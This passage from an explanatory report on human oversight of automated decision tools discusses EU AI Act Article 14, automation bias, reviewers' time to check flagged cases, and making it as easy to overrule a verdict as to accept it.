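Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require people to judge before they see a verdict. Awareness of automation bias alone may not be enough, since teaching people about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. Technical standards could set more specific requirements, but European Parliament Research reports that most were still under development in October 2026.

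### Time and authority to disagree

A reviewer who is allowed to overrule a tool also needs enough time to check whether it is wrong. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court where the legal assistant's developers worked have an average of four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements. The law students took nearly six minutes to check seven requirements without the assistant and a little over four minutes with it. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests for default judgment in a sample, although the researchers found serious defects in six.

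Before buying a detector, an employer can estimate how long reviewers will need to check its flags. In the worked example, spending ten minutes on each of the 670 flags would take about 112 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. If the employer allows only one week, reviewers will have to skip most of the checks or rush them. The employer would do better to raise the detector's threshold, hire more reviewers or openly decide which flags to leave unchecked than to expect reviewers to check every flag properly in that time.

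Overruling a verdict should also take no more effort than accepting it. If accepting takes one click but overruling requires a written explanation and a manager's approval, people will accept verdicts they doubt. An employer who wants written reasons could require them for a random sample of both acceptances and overrulings. When the evidence is unclear, reviewers also need permission to leave a case undecided and contact the photographer, the student or another doctor. The deadline should be extended until that person replies, because a reviewer who must decide sooner has little to rely on except the verdict.
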